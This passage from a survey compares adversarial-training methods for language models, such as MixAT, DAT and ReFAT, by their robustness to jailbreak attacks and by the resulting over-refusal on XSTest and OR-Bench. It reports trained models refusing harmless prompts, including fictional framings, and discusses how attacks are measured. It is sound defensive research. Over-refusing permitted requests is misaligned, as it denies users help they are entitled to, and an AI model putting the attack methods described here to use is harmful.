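In a comparison in *MixAT*, changing the training prompts changed both robustness and usefulness. The results below are for Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023. The last column gives the share of harmless requests, written as commands, that the model answered.

| Training prompts | Any attack | XSTest | Harmless commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
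| Requests with perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 67.5% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Paraphrased requests | 77.5% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Both of these, in separate batches | 22.5% | 47.2% | 85.0% |
| Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% | 97.5% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 7.5% | 56.4% | 92.5% |

MixAT, which perturbs paraphrases instead of only the original requests, made the model much more robust than CAT did. The share of XSTest prompts the model answered was also 24 percentage points higher. More varied data can therefore reduce over-refusal, but on Llama3-8B, MixAT scored lower than CAT on XSTest (40.0% versus 48.4%).

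*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested DAT independently, comparing it with a version of LAT that steers the model towards fixed harmful answers and with the paper's own method. That method perturbs an early layer in many directions at once, chosen to make the changes in the model's behaviour as large and as varied as possible. The paper measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harm scores below are averages over seven attacks, and lower is better.

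| Model | Measure | Original | LAT | DAT | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harm score | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Harm score | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
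| Mistral-7B | Harmless prompts refused | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

DAT was slightly more robust than LAT on all three models and refused fewer harmless prompts. Its robustness advantage was much smaller than in Hu and colleagues' tests, which included the diffusion attack. On translated requests, one of the weaknesses that motivated DAT, DAT scored 4.12 on Llama-3-8B, almost the same as LAT's 4.21.

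Chen and colleagues' method did best on most measures, but its training data included 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. They kept these separate from the test prompts, but training on one part of a benchmark gives a model an advantage on the rest. The method's results may therefore come more from adding harmless borderline prompts than from the perturbations.

They also argued that the diversity of the adversarial examples matters more than their number. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions gave about the same robustness as training with all 512. Showing that diversity was the reason 64 were enough would require a comparison with 64 similar directions.

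The choice of benchmark can hide over-refusal. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that models trained with its method, ReFAT, refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ReFAT raised Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts from 10.0% to 29.9%. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are a poor test of whether a model can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also reports that circuit breakers and LAT sharply increased refusals on OR-Bench.

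The attacks in a model's training data affect which harmless requests it refuses. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained on attack prompts discovered through reinforcement learning became robust to a wider range of attacks than models trained on fixed templates. It answered over 60% of the XSTest prompts in factual categories but refused over 70% of those that involved figurative language, fictional characters' privacy, or games and stories. Many jailbreaks use fictional framings, so the model had learned to treat the framing as a warning sign. R2D2's model made the same kind of mistake with commands.

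### Adversarial examples written by people

People can also write varied adversarial examples. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied this for a classification task. Given a paragraph, a model had to decide whether a sentence followed from it. Paid workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds, under three conditions:

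- They wrote without seeing a model.
- They tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- They tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the examples collected so far.

Each condition produced 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 remained after other workers checked the labels. The test set had about 1,000 sentences that researchers wrote without trying to fool a model, so accuracy on it is closer to clean accuracy than to robustness under attack.

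Ordinary examples gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but their benefit soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, training on examples written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary examples, which implies about 79% accuracy with ordinary examples. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The examples written against the updated model were also the most varied in wording and the least similar to one another. They cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value because fewer were needed.

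The models improved only on the ten paragraphs. On two test sets with other texts, all three did about as well as the model from before the first round. Human-written examples thus broadened coverage of a small domain, but the experiment did not test whether they would do the same for open-ended requests. DAT's prompts are much cheaper to produce, but they come from one generator and are never updated as the model improves.

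### No agreed budget and no standard attack

Results for language models are harder to compare than results for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that research on attacks against language models lacks the definitions that made progress on images measurable. A budget of 8/255 keeps an altered photograph close to the original, but no such limit makes sense for prompts if the model should never produce harmful text. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers ask another language model to judge the answers, and that model can be wrong or open to attack. Researchers also need to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, but usefulness is just as hard to define.

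Language models also have no counterpart to AutoAttack. Gradient-based attacks on images reliably find very damaging perturbations, but human experts still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do, according to Rando and colleagues. A new attack can therefore overturn earlier results. *MixAT* reports that the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was below 20%, but when Hu and colleagues added the diffusion attack, the share for the released Llama3-8B model was 77%.

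Even scores on the same usefulness benchmark can differ between studies. The original Llama3-8B scores 98.0% on XSTest in *MixAT* but 66.0% in Hu and colleagues' tests. The version trained with MixAT and optimised strings has similar scores in both, at 47.6% and 45.6%. The measured drop in usefulness after adversarial training is therefore about 50 points in *MixAT* and 20 in Hu and colleagues' tests.

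Without a perturbation budget, researchers limit the attacker's effort in different ways. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks on language models, records the number of queries, elapsed time and computation, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling answers. The number of samples alone can change the result greatly. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a thousand tries on average, an attacker who samples ten answers succeeds about 1% of the time, and one who samples a thousand succeeds about 63% of the time.
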